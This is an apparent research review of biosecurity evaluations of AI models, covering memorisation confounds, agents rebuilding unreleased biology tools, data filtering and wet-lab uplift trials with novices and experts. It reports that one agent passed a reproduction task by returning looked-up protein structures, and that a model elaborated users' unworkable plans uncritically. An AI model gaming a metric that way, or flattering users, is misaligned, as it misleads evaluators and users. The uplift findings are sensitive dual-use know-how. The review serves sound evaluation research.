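A model could score 61% by remembering 61% of the answers and working out none of the others, by remembering 35% and working out 40% of the rest, or by remembering none and working out 61%. Its performance on new problems depends on $s$, the share of unremembered answers it can work out, which could be 0%, 40% or 61%. To measure $s$, evaluators would have to add equally hard questions whose answers the model cannot have seen.

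GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on a newer version of the test, which SecureBio designed to be more resistant to shortcuts. This is good evidence that the model was not just exploiting the way the original questions were written. It is weaker evidence about whether the model relied on memory, since a remembered fact can help with either version.

The same ambiguity affects comparisons between models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored roughly three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on both versions of the virology test, but lower on two other tests, one of molecular biology and one of highly specialised biological knowledge. GPT-6.2 Astra may have lost some facts, or it may reason less well about those subjects. SecureBio also excluded refused questions from the scores, so they measure what the model can answer, not how much help an ordinary user would get. Good answers to set questions also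 do not guarantee good advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that models were frequently wrong in a 2025 trial with laboratory novices.

Liu, Ho and colleagues write in *LifeSciBench* that the vast majority of biology benchmarks ask narrow questions that test only knowledge. Some benchmarks test lookup separately, such as FutureHouse's *LAB-Bench*, which has sections on extracting information from scientific papers and retrieving it from databases. A model that doesn't remember the answer can still succeed in these sections by finding it.

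Evaluators can also test one model with and without the ability to look things up. *BIABench* (2026) cites such a comparison for Biomni, a biology agent whose software connects a language model to tools, databases and protocols. The software raised the model's score on written biomedical questions by 6 to 12 percentage points. The databases contributed at most this much, because the software also gave the model tools and organised its work.

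### Questions whose answers are not in print

The simplest way to rule out remembered answers is to use questions newer than the training text. OpenAI did this after its Astra model scored 100% on a test of exploiting known software flaws. The company worried that the training data included the material, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August 2026. Astra still did much better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, so it could not have remembered them from a published account.

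Biologists can go further and use unpublished results. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), describes an exploratory test of this kind called Bio-Probe. OpenAI collected 21 private results from experiments that seven academics had run in 2025 or 2026. The model receives a description of the experiment and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the experiment supports it.

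Asking a model to predict experimental results that were not in its training data prevents it from recalling the answer, but it can still use background knowledge. A model trained on thousands of papers about similar experiments may predict the result by analogy, and one trained on more of them may do so more accurately without reasoning any better. Related results may also be public, for example in an earlier paper from the same laboratory. A good score would therefore show that a model can apply its knowledge to a new case. This is more useful for a threat model than a closed-book score, but it still depends on both knowledge and reasoning.

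The small number of results is a more basic problem. If each one counts as a single yes-or-no question, a model that guessed at random would get 14 or more of the 21 right about 9% of the time. Scientists also tend to test hypotheses they think are true. If two-thirds of these hypotheses were true, a model that gave every one a probability of two-thirds would look well calibrated without understanding any of the experiments. Evaluators could check for this by rerunning the test without the description of the experiment.

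OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get new ideas for biological threats from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They found it weak at combining known concepts into something new. The same model scores almost three times the expert baseline on the virology test, which suggests that it is better at answering questions about biology than at inventing. But the experts deliberately used minimal, open-ended prompts, so they may not have seen its best work.

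### Rebuilding a tool from its description

Some developers of biological AI tools publish a paper about their method but keep the program private, either to sell it or because someone could misuse it. Keeping it private offers little protection against misuse if an AI agent can rebuild the tool from the paper. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio, tested whether agents can do this by giving them different amounts of information about the same tools.

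The study used three tools. ProteinMPNN, released in 2022, proposes a sequence of amino acids that should fold into a given protein shape. RFdiffusion3, from 2025, generates the shapes themselves and is much more complex. The third is an unnamed commercial program for designing molecules. Its makers have described it in a paper but never released the code, so it is the closest of the three to the case that matters for safeguards.

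Each agent had to write and train its own version of one function of the tool. In half the attempts it received only the abstract of the original paper, and in the other half the full paper with its supplements. Everything else was the same: 12 hours on one graphics processor, no internet, the training data, and a way to measure its own progress. Four agents made three attempts at each tool with each amount of information, for a total of 72 attempts. A fifth agent, Claude Fable 5, refused the task.

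The score, called *reproduction fidelity*, is the new tool's result as a percentage of the original tool's result on the same measure. The table gives the average of three attempts, first with the abstract and then with the full paper.

| Agent | Commercial tool | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.6 / 100.7 | 101.0 / 109.5 | 19.6 / 22.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.8 / 99.5 | 82.1 / 90.5 | 101.1 / 99.6 (lookup tables) |
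| Kimi K3 | 100.7 / 99.2 | 87.1 / 92.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 100.5 / 99.9 | 67.9 / 76.7 | 2.1 / 18.2 |

ProteinMPNN gives the clearest comparison. Giving agents the full paper instead of only the abstract raised the average score from 84.5% to 92.2%, and each of the four agents improved by 5 to 9 points. The choice of agent mattered much more. Claude Opus 5 scored about 33 points higher than Qwen3.8-2.4T whether they had the abstract or the full paper. With only the abstract, it also scored higher than any other agent's average with the full paper.

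Reasoning may not explain that whole difference, because the agents may also have remembered different amounts. ProteinMPNN's code has been public for years, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues looked for signs that the agents had seen it. They had another model read the records of the 24 ProteinMPNN attempts, and it flagged 17 for clear or possible recall. They also measured how much of each agent's code matched long stretches of the original. The overlap was highest for Claude Opus 5 with only the abstract, at 6.3% on average. An agent given only the abstract may therefore have known much more than the abstract contained.

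Copying is unlikely to fully explain Claude Opus 5's success, though. When the researchers ran the original ProteinMPNN training code for the same 12 hours, without adjusting it to the shorter time, the result reached only 89% of the published performance. Claude Opus 5 averaged 101% when given the abstract, so it must have done something better suited to the time available. A score above 100% doesn't make the new tool better overall, since the agents, unlike the original developers, were optimising for one particular measure.

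The results for the commercial tool cannot show whether the full paper helped, because every agent came close to the maximum fidelity with the abstract alone. Fidelity here is based on the share of generated molecules that are chemically valid. The original tool scores 97.5%, so the highest possible fidelity is about 102.6%. Validity is also a weak test, since a valid molecule may not do anything useful, and the agents rebuilt only the first stage of a larger program.

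The RFdiffusion3 results show how a score can mislead. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the original almost perfectly, but its program looked up known protein structures and returned them instead of generating new ones. The best attempts by Claude Opus 5 reached about 60%, but almost all of their shapes lacked a structural element found in 98% of the original's shapes. Muthupandiyan and colleagues therefore count no attempt as a clear success. The original training code also scored zero after 12 hours, so the agents may have run out of computing time, which more information would not have fixed.

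These results weaken the case for relying on keeping code secret. The agents reproduced useful functions of two tools from published descriptions, and the average cost per attempt ranged from $13 to $31, depending on the tool. Giving them an abstract instead of the full paper made only a modest difference. But every agent received the already collected training data, and agents working on RFdiffusion3 also received a related trained model. The study therefore does not show what would happen if developers withheld the data, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues suggest exploring controls on data as a safeguard.

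Newer agents seem more capable. In December 2026, SecureBio reported that a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the ReproBAIT tasks. These scores alone do not show how the model achieved them, which matters because GPT-5.6 Sol used lookup tables. The software around a model can also make it look less capable than it is. In separate three-hour runs on ProteinMPNN with the full paper, Kimi K3 scored 71.9% with the study's standard software and 0% with Claude Code, probably because it had trouble using the tools.

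Other researchers control more finely what agents are told. Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) give agents a machine-learning paper and its code with key functions removed. Removing more functions gradually shifts the task from running existing code to writing all of it. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, give agents the data and a description of the methods from a social-science study, but not the paper, its code or its results. This limits what agents see during the test, though a model may still remember a well-known study from training.

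### Removing facts from the training text

Evaluators can control a model's memory more directly by filtering its training text. Developers train two models the same way, except that they remove documents about a hazardous subject from one model's training text. Both models then answer the same closed-book questions, and the difference between their scores shows how much the removed text contributed. Training a model to refuse is different, because the model may still have the knowledge it withholds.

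In the second half of the experiment, evaluators put the missing facts into the prompt. If the filtered model then matches the unfiltered one, it lacked only the information. If it still does worse, the filter may have removed background knowledge needed to understand the facts, or models may use facts learned in training better than facts read in a prompt. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in context.

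Filtering is therefore most useful against people who know neither the filtered facts nor what to search for. It does much less against someone who already has the right document and needs help understanding it, or against an agent that can search the internet on its own. A developer who tests a filtered model only with closed-book questions will overestimate the protection in both cases.

The comparison also depends on how accurate the filter is. A loose filter lets through some hazardous facts in otherwise harmless documents, while a strict one also removes ordinary biology. A lower score after strict filtering could therefore reflect the loss of hazardous knowledge or of general biology. Evaluators can check for the loss of general knowledge by testing both models on harmless questions from neighbouring subjects, where a good filter should make little difference.

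### Having the data and reading it correctly

A model can also have all the necessary information in front of it and misread it. Laboratory results are often hard to read, and a researcher who photographs a failed experiment may not see what went wrong, even though the photograph shows it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in which an agent must interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI points out that tests built from published charts and images may miss the ambiguity of everyday results, because scientists choose the clearest examples for their papers.

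In these tests, evaluators supply the observation and the model has to interpret it. The model may still answer wrongly because it missed a faint mark in an image, did not know what such a mark usually means, or drew the wrong conclusion from it. Evaluators could separate the first cause from the other two by repeating each task with an expert's written description in place of the image. If the model then succeeded, it probably failed the first time because it did not see the mark.

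OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) describes a test of 129 problems that use simulated datasets. Nobody may know the right answer to a question about real data, but the designers know exactly what produced each simulated dataset. They also checked that plausible but mistaken analyses give wrong answers. The agent receives a messy dataset, a short description of the experiment and standard analysis software.

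In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7% of these problems at its highest reasoning setting and fewer than 10% at its lowest. This is one of the cleanest comparisons available, because the model, its memory and the data were the same at both settings. But the model probably ran more analyses of the data at the higher setting, so it may have found more information as well as making better use of the information it already had. One reviewer thought most of the agents' failures came from problems in the data, such as mislabelled ancestry, that the agents were not cautious enough to catch.

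*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a different test from FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, uses real records from drug discovery and genomics. Each of its 20 tasks gives an agent the records up to a point where a laboratory had to decide what to do next. The agent makes that decision, and graders compare it with the laboratory's. The best of five agents, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the grading criteria. The agents met 47% of the criteria for identifying something, but only 21% of those for choosing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

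Reilly and colleagues then selected five central decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task. Each sentence pointed GPT-6 Astra towards evidence it already had, without giving the answer, and the model got all five right. In one task, most agents had designed the right experiment but ranked it second. With the added sentence "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander", the task score rose from 20% to 75%.

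Each task with a hint had only one run, but luck is unlikely to explain the results. Even if the model had a 20% chance of getting each decision right without help, it would get all five right only about 0.03% of the time. Reilly and colleagues conclude that the agents have the knowledge but do not reliably recall it, and that reasoning is the bottleneck. Their company, Gamow Labs, sells tasks of this kind, so it stands to gain from that conclusion.

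However, the hints may have done more than direct attention. The advice about causes and bystanders is a general rule for choosing experiments, which a good supervisor might give a student. In another task, the hint was to judge a measurement by its whole distribution, when every agent had looked mainly at the peak. Practical know-how that fits into a sentence counts as information in the terms used here, so these hints supplied information. The experiment does show that the model needed only a small addition and could use it immediately. For a threat model, this means that a user who knows which question to ask may get much more from a model than its unaided score suggests.

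The grading would also penalize an agent for a sensible choice that differed from the laboratory's actual decision, even though that decision is not always the best one. GeneBench-Pro avoids this problem by using simulated data, but real laboratories do not know in advance what produced their results.

### Testing memory and lookup together

Most of these tests change one source of information at a time. To find out whether looking something up can replace remembering it, evaluators need four versions of the same test: with and without the facts in memory, and with and without lookup. Let $S_{ML}$ be the score, where $M$ is 1 if the model remembers the relevant facts and $L$ is 1 if it can look them up. The value of memory is then

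$$S_{10} - S_{00} \quad \text{without lookup, and} \quad S_{11} - S_{01} \quad \text{with it.}$$

Suppose an ordinary model scores 60% without lookup and 70% with it, while a filtered model scores 25% without lookup and 60% with it. Filtering lowers the score by 35 points without lookup but by only 10 with it. Developers need all four scores because testing only without lookup would overstate how much the filter hinders attackers who have a search engine.

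The tests described above fit into the four cells as follows, although some of them fit only roughly.

| | No lookup | Lookup or supplied documents |
|---|---|---|
| **Facts in memory** | Virology Capabilities Test | Biomni agent on biomedical questions; ProteinMPNN with the full paper |
| **Facts not in memory** | Bio-Probe; filtered models | Filtered models with the facts in the prompt |

The ProteinMPNN runs with only an abstract fall between the two columns, since an abstract is a very short document. Bio-Probe belongs in the bottom row only because the model cannot remember the result, but it may remember a great deal of relevant biology. A model given the full paper also has an easier task than one that has to find the paper first. Tests that supply raw data, such as BioBasicsBench, do not fit in the table because their information comes from observation. Evaluators have to report that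 source separately, as they do the access an agent starts with in a test on a computer network.

Cells from different tests are hard to compare because the questions and models differ. Researchers can fill all four cells using the same questions if they test two models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered. But this requires training a model twice, which is very expensive for the largest models.

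Using unpublished results is a cheaper way to test a large model without the answer in its memory. But they can't be used to test how the model does when it can look information up, because there is nothing to look up, and a document containing the result would give away the answer. *SynthWorlds* solves this problem for harmless questions by using invented worlds. Evaluators can supply documents about these worlds, and the model still has to work out the answer from them.

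Evaluators could do something similar with ReproBAIT by using a tool that its developers had never described in public. They would give some agents only the task and the data, and give others the unpublished paper as well. The agents could still draw on general knowledge of biology and programming, but not on any memory of the tool.

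## Laboratory trials with people advised by AI

In the tests described so far, a model had to produce an answer or a program itself. When a model advises a person instead, that person decides what to ask and which advice to trust, and then does the work by hand. Suppose a novice ends up with a workable plan with probability $a$, and succeeds in carrying out a workable plan with probability $h$. The chance of success is then

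$$P = a\,h.$$

Good advice can raise $a$ by supplying facts and reasoning. It can also raise $h$ somewhat, for example by explaining why an attempt failed, but the person must still do the lab work. A trial that records only whether people succeed measures the product of $a$ and $h$, so it cannot distinguish bad plans from poor execution.

In trials so far, AI has helped novices much more with biology work done on a computer (*in silico*) than with work on real biological material (*wet-lab* work).

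### The Active Site trial

The largest wet-lab trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and 76 to use the internet alone, with language models blocked. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using AI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

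Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and worked alone on five tasks. They measured tiny volumes of liquid accurately (pipetting), kept human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembled pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), produced a harmless virus, and measured an amount of RNA. Cell culture, cloning and virus production were the core tasks, which together modeled how someone would make a virus from its genetic sequence.

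Active Site provided the laboratory, equipment and materials. It told participants what to achieve, but they had to find a method themselves and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* was completion of the whole core sequence. Four people in the AI group completed it, compared with five in the internet group. The AI group had slightly higher success rates on most of the individual tasks.

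| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The largest difference was in cell culture. If AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in favour of the AI group about 6% of the time (P = 0.059), just above the usual 5% cut-off. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%, P = 0.025). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because attendance was not randomly assigned and Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several tasks. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average, and with fewer attempts.

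Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimate that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the true figure lies between 0.74, a 26% reduction, and 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35). The researchers added this analysis after low completion rates weakened their planned one, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance.

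Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The AI group was ahead at every step except the final step of cloning. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody can reach the fifth step of a task without passing the first four, so a group that starts well will tend to stay ahead. Using the furthest step each person reached, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress. AI probably helped novices get started and get further, even though few of them finished.

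*Statistical power* is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. Outside forecasters also expected many more successes than occurred. With only five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a statistically significant result. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI had tripled them. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence against a very large effect, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

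*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States that was far too small to detect even a large effect. Ten employees with no wet-lab experience were asked to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a procedure that takes about three days. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three people with AI and one without it completed the procedure on the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals rose to four with AI and three without, and chemical analysis confirmed the protein for three of the four and two of the three. If AI had no effect, a final result at least as favourable to it as four to three would still occur by chance half of the time.

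Experts at Los Alamos also helped participants in both groups who got stuck, and a lone novice could not count on such help. The researchers' observations were more informative than the counts. In early sessions, participants used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it often told them to press a red button on machines that had none. These people needed correct information about the machine, so better manual skill would not have helped them. The problem seemed to disappear with o1, although participants complained that they had to search through its long answers for what they needed.

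### Novices and experts at a computer

AI makes a much larger difference when novices only have to answer questions or write programs. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tests and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

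Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Someone who is right 5% of the time has odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, so people with AI were right roughly three and a half times as often. The cell-culture result in the Active Site trial is an odds ratio of about 1.8. Participants in both studies used several of the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a difference in the AI is unlikely to explain the gap between the two results.

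Novices with AI did better than experts without it on three of the four test sets with an expert baseline. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts scored 22.2%, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and Zhang and colleagues gave the novices ample time. The results on question sets also come from only ten people, who alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47 people worked on the programming and long-form tasks.

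The novices often scored lower than the models did alone. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. The comparison is a little unfair to the novices, who could not know in advance which model would do best. Still, those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher, while 83% of novices tried to check what the models told them and about half were unsure what to believe when they compared models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, novices with AI beat the best model by 27.8% to 21.1%, but this exception is less convincing because a few participants found the questions online.

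Deferring to a model that is usually right improves a test score, but in a laboratory, following one wrong instruction can ruin a week's work, and a novice may not find out which instruction was wrong.

A long virology task in the same study separates information from advice more clearly than the other tests, because Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper. The advantage of having AI disappeared. People with AI scored 53.4%, and people without it scored 58.2%. The researchers suspect that the paper supplied much of what AI would otherwise have helped people find. This fits the idea that AI mainly improves access to information, but the result is hard to interpret because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

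Trained biologists also write better plans with AI. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report that accompanied the model, describes a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail. Twelve people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and ten using the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Mythos Preview protocols were also significantly better than those of six people who had only the internet. Even the best Mythos Preview protocol had two critical failures, so none would have worked as written.

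Anthropic considers an average below 1.8 critical failures per protocol, or 10% of the 18, notable. At that average, most protocols could still contain at least one critical failure. If each of the 18 occurred independently in 10% of protocols, about 15% of protocols ($0.9^{18}$) would avoid them all. For a threat model, the share of protocols with no critical failure matters more than the average number, because one is enough to stop an attacker who cannot find and correct it.

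Like the novices, the biologists added little to the model's performance. Working alone as an agent, the model averaged 4.0 critical failures over five runs, close to the result for biologists using it. In a separate trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated a user's unworkable idea without questioning it. Such a model is most useful to people who can already recognize unworkable ideas.

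### Where the cloning attempts failed

Anthropic says that someone with a perfect protocol would still be far from succeeding in the laboratory, because the procedure is difficult even for experts. Many people explained the Active Site result in the same way, saying that the models contained enough information but the novices lacked tacit knowledge.

The original cloning data seemed to support this. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials for the task, and Hong and colleagues recorded 56 of them as requesting the right ones. Only 12 went on to make the correct DNA, which would mean that almost four in five of the people with the right materials failed at the lab work.

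In November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, checked this against the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Before starting the bench work, participants had to work out from the DNA sequences which fragments would fit together and then choose a way of joining them, all of which they could do on a computer. Many people whom Hong and colleagues had recorded as requesting the right fragments had also requested wrong ones, so Rodriguez and colleagues looked at which fragments each person had used in their last attempt.

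| Outcome of the cloning task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong fragments | 27 |
| Used the right fragments but the wrong method | 4 |
| Had a workable plan but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 65 people who did not succeed, 31 (48%) were following a plan that could not have worked. Another 17 (26%) had a workable plan but failed to carry it out, and the remaining 17 never requested materials.

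Of the 60 people who requested materials, 29 had a workable plan ($a$ = 48%), and 12 of those 29 succeeded ($h$ = 41%). If all 60 had had a workable plan and $h$ had stayed the same, about 25 would have succeeded. If instead everyone with a workable plan had carried it out, 29 would have succeeded. Planning and execution therefore limited this group's success by similar amounts. The figure of 25 is probably too high, because people who worked out the right plan may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues make a similar point when they say that the success rate at the hands-on stage "could be as high as 41%".

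Rodriguez and colleagues saw in the conversations that the models often gave wrong advice, and Hong and colleagues also report that models frequently produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. But some participants may have chosen their fragments without asking the model, or may have left out information it needed. The 31 unworkable plans are therefore an upper limit on the number of people who failed at this stage because of bad advice. The counts also cover only the AI group, so they can't be used to judge whether these people planned any worse than those with the internet alone.

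Novices are poorly equipped to notice this kind of mistake, and even experts can miss it outside their own subject. Several specialists who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic said it helped most in the subjects they knew least about. One warned that this might be partly because people find it hard to recognise errors in unfamiliar fields.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and respond better to poorly written prompts. This should raise $a$. If all 60 people had a workable plan and $h$ stayed at 41%, the AI group's success rate at cloning would double from 16% to about 32%. The gain could be larger if newer models also helped more people to get started or to correct their mistakes at the bench. Better advice could help novices substantially, but most of them would still fail.

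### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The reanalysis weakens the claim that a lack of tacit knowledge stopped the novices, but does not refute it, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. How much protection such failures offer depends on how quickly an attacker could learn whatever those 17 people lacked.

In October 2026 Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argued that it offers little. Writing for SecureBio, they object to treating everything from pipetting to expert intuition as a single barrier, and they estimate how long different skills take to learn:

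| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as pipetting | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a whole procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the need for expert judgement is a barrier, but they think the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, which are well documented and quick to learn, and that many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in which teams engineer biological systems. Some teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

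These examples show that many people can learn laboratory skills. They are less informative about someone working in secret, because most students have teachers to correct them, colleagues to ask and a working laboratory. The time estimates also come from the authors' experience, about 60 years combined, rather than an experiment.

Active Site's trial is a better test because nobody taught its participants laboratory technique. Half of the internet group met the pipetting standard within about three days. More than half learned to keep human cells growing through three successive rounds, a task that many people had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. Both results support Jia and colleagues' view of basic skills.

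The virus production results are harder to reconcile with their view. Across both groups, 95 people succeeded at cell culture but only 23 at virus production. Some of the others may have run out of time, since they had to pass cell culture before they could start. Even so, most of those who passed cell culture did not master the more complex procedure in eight weeks with full access to a well-equipped laboratory.

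Text may also be a poor way to teach technique. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn sterile technique or what healthy cells look like better from a demonstration. But anyone can look up a video, so some of this know-how is tacit only in the sense that text conveys it badly. A model that could watch a novice work and correct mistakes might pass on more of it. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, so they did not use even the limited visual feedback available to them.

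Participants' own reasoning seems to have mattered as well. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning had nearly twice the odds of succeeding at cell culture, and access to AI did not detectably change this relationship. So there is no sign that the models' reasoning made up for weaker reasoning by the user. Prior biology experience made no detectable difference, but Active Site had excluded anyone with much experience, so this result does not apply to trained biologists.

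Some researchers have drawn stronger conclusions about tacit knowledge from what models can do on a computer. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue from examples that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI may be lowering the barrier of tacit technical knowledge, although they acknowledge that their participants did no physical work. Such evidence shows that a model can supply good guidance, but not that a novice will obtain it, recognise it among wrong answers and manage to carry it out.

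The evidence fits Jia and colleagues' division between quickly learned skills and slowly acquired judgement better than it fits a single barrier. AI cannot yet reliably substitute for that judgement. According to Reilly and colleagues, only human experts reliably choose the most informative next experiment, and the AI agents they tested did especially badly at it. A novice would need this help when an experiment fails for an undocumented reason.

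### What no trial has measured

No published trial has randomly assigned trained biologists to do laboratory work with or without AI. Anthropic's trials with PhD-level biologists tested only written plans. This gap is important because the same improvement in planning raises the chance of success more for someone who is better able to carry out the plan. If AI raises $a$ by 30 percentage points, the chance of success rises by 6 points for a novice with an $h$ of 20% and by 24 points for an expert with an $h$ of 80%. Experts may have less room to improve their plans, but they are also more likely to notice bad advice before acting on it.

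In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Trials with novices can't confirm or refute this judgment, because such attackers can hire experienced staff and buy equipment.

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site study, gives three reasons why studies of experts are difficult in a personal post published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Teams of experts are harder to recruit than novices, success is harder to define in new research than in an established procedure, and research that someone could misuse needs closer oversight. Righetti recommends that researchers start piloting studies of experts now.

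No one has published a repeat of the novice trial with 2026 models either. Developers released four new frontier models while the 2025 trial was under way, so its results were already partly out of date when it ended. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and Righetti thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money. Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year, each covering several models, and using them to check whether quicker tests still predict what people can do.

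Neither wet-lab trial included obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory. Participants in both worked alone, so the trials do not show whether AI could help a team divide the work. Active Site's participants also did not have to join the tasks into one continuous procedure. They received ready-made DNA for virus production, so they could produce the virus without having succeeded at cloning. In the AI group, 14 people produced the virus and 12 completed the cloning task, but only four did both.

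A future trial could also be designed to separate planning from execution, so that researchers don't have to work out the difference from notebooks afterward. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a procedure into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. Researchers could go further and give half the people in each group a correct plan written by an expert. If AI helped only the people without that plan, it would mainly be contributing to planning. If it also helped those who had the plan, it would be improving their work at the bench.

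## AI systems that run laboratory equipment and robots

In the trials with novices, people did the lab work themselves, and many failed even with a workable plan. An AI system connected to laboratory equipment can do some of that work, but getting from a plan to a physical result takes several steps. The system writes a protocol that a trained person could follow, then turns it into machine instructions, such as which slot holds which tube and how much liquid the pipette should draw. The equipment carries out the instructions, instruments measure the outcome, and the system corrects its plan for the next attempt.

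Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, recommend that evaluators separately measure information gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure. Most tests cover only some of these. In the automated laboratories of 2025 and 2026, people and machines divided the work.

| Step | What AI and machines do | What people still do |
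|---|---|---|
| Written protocol | Draft it from a request in ordinary language | Set the goal and confirm that materials are available |
| Machine instructions | Write code for the instruments | Describe what is on the robot's deck |
| Execution | Move liquids and samples, heat, mix | Build the laboratory, prepare reagents, restock, repair |
| Sensing | Take measurements and return the data | Interpret some results and notice faults the software missed |
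| Correction | Revise the code or the protocol | Step in after some equipment failures |

### From a plausible protocol to code that runs

*A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BioLab bench, which measures what happens between the first two steps. It has 294 tasks based on 98 expert protocols. For each task, the researchers graded the quality of a system's code, including its safety and how closely it followed the protocol, and checked whether it would run. To pass the second check, the code had to be valid, its quantities had to match the procedure, and the robot's own software had to accept it. The software rejected code that put two items in the same slot or used a volume outside the pipette's range.

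General-purpose models scored between 77 and 86 out of 100 for quality, but the best one's code passed the second check on only 35% of tasks. A threat model based on the quality scores alone would greatly overstate how often these models could operate the robot.

ProtoPilot, which Jiang and colleagues designed, passed 96.6% of the tasks. It combines a model trained to write protocols with a library of experts' practical rules and software that checks each stage against the one before. Better information and more checking therefore closed most of the gap, without any change to the robot. The same team also built the benchmark, which is a reason for caution, but ProtoPilot did well on a different make of robot too, passing 88.2% of 34 tasks, compared with 32.4% for the specialised assistant OpenTrons-AI.

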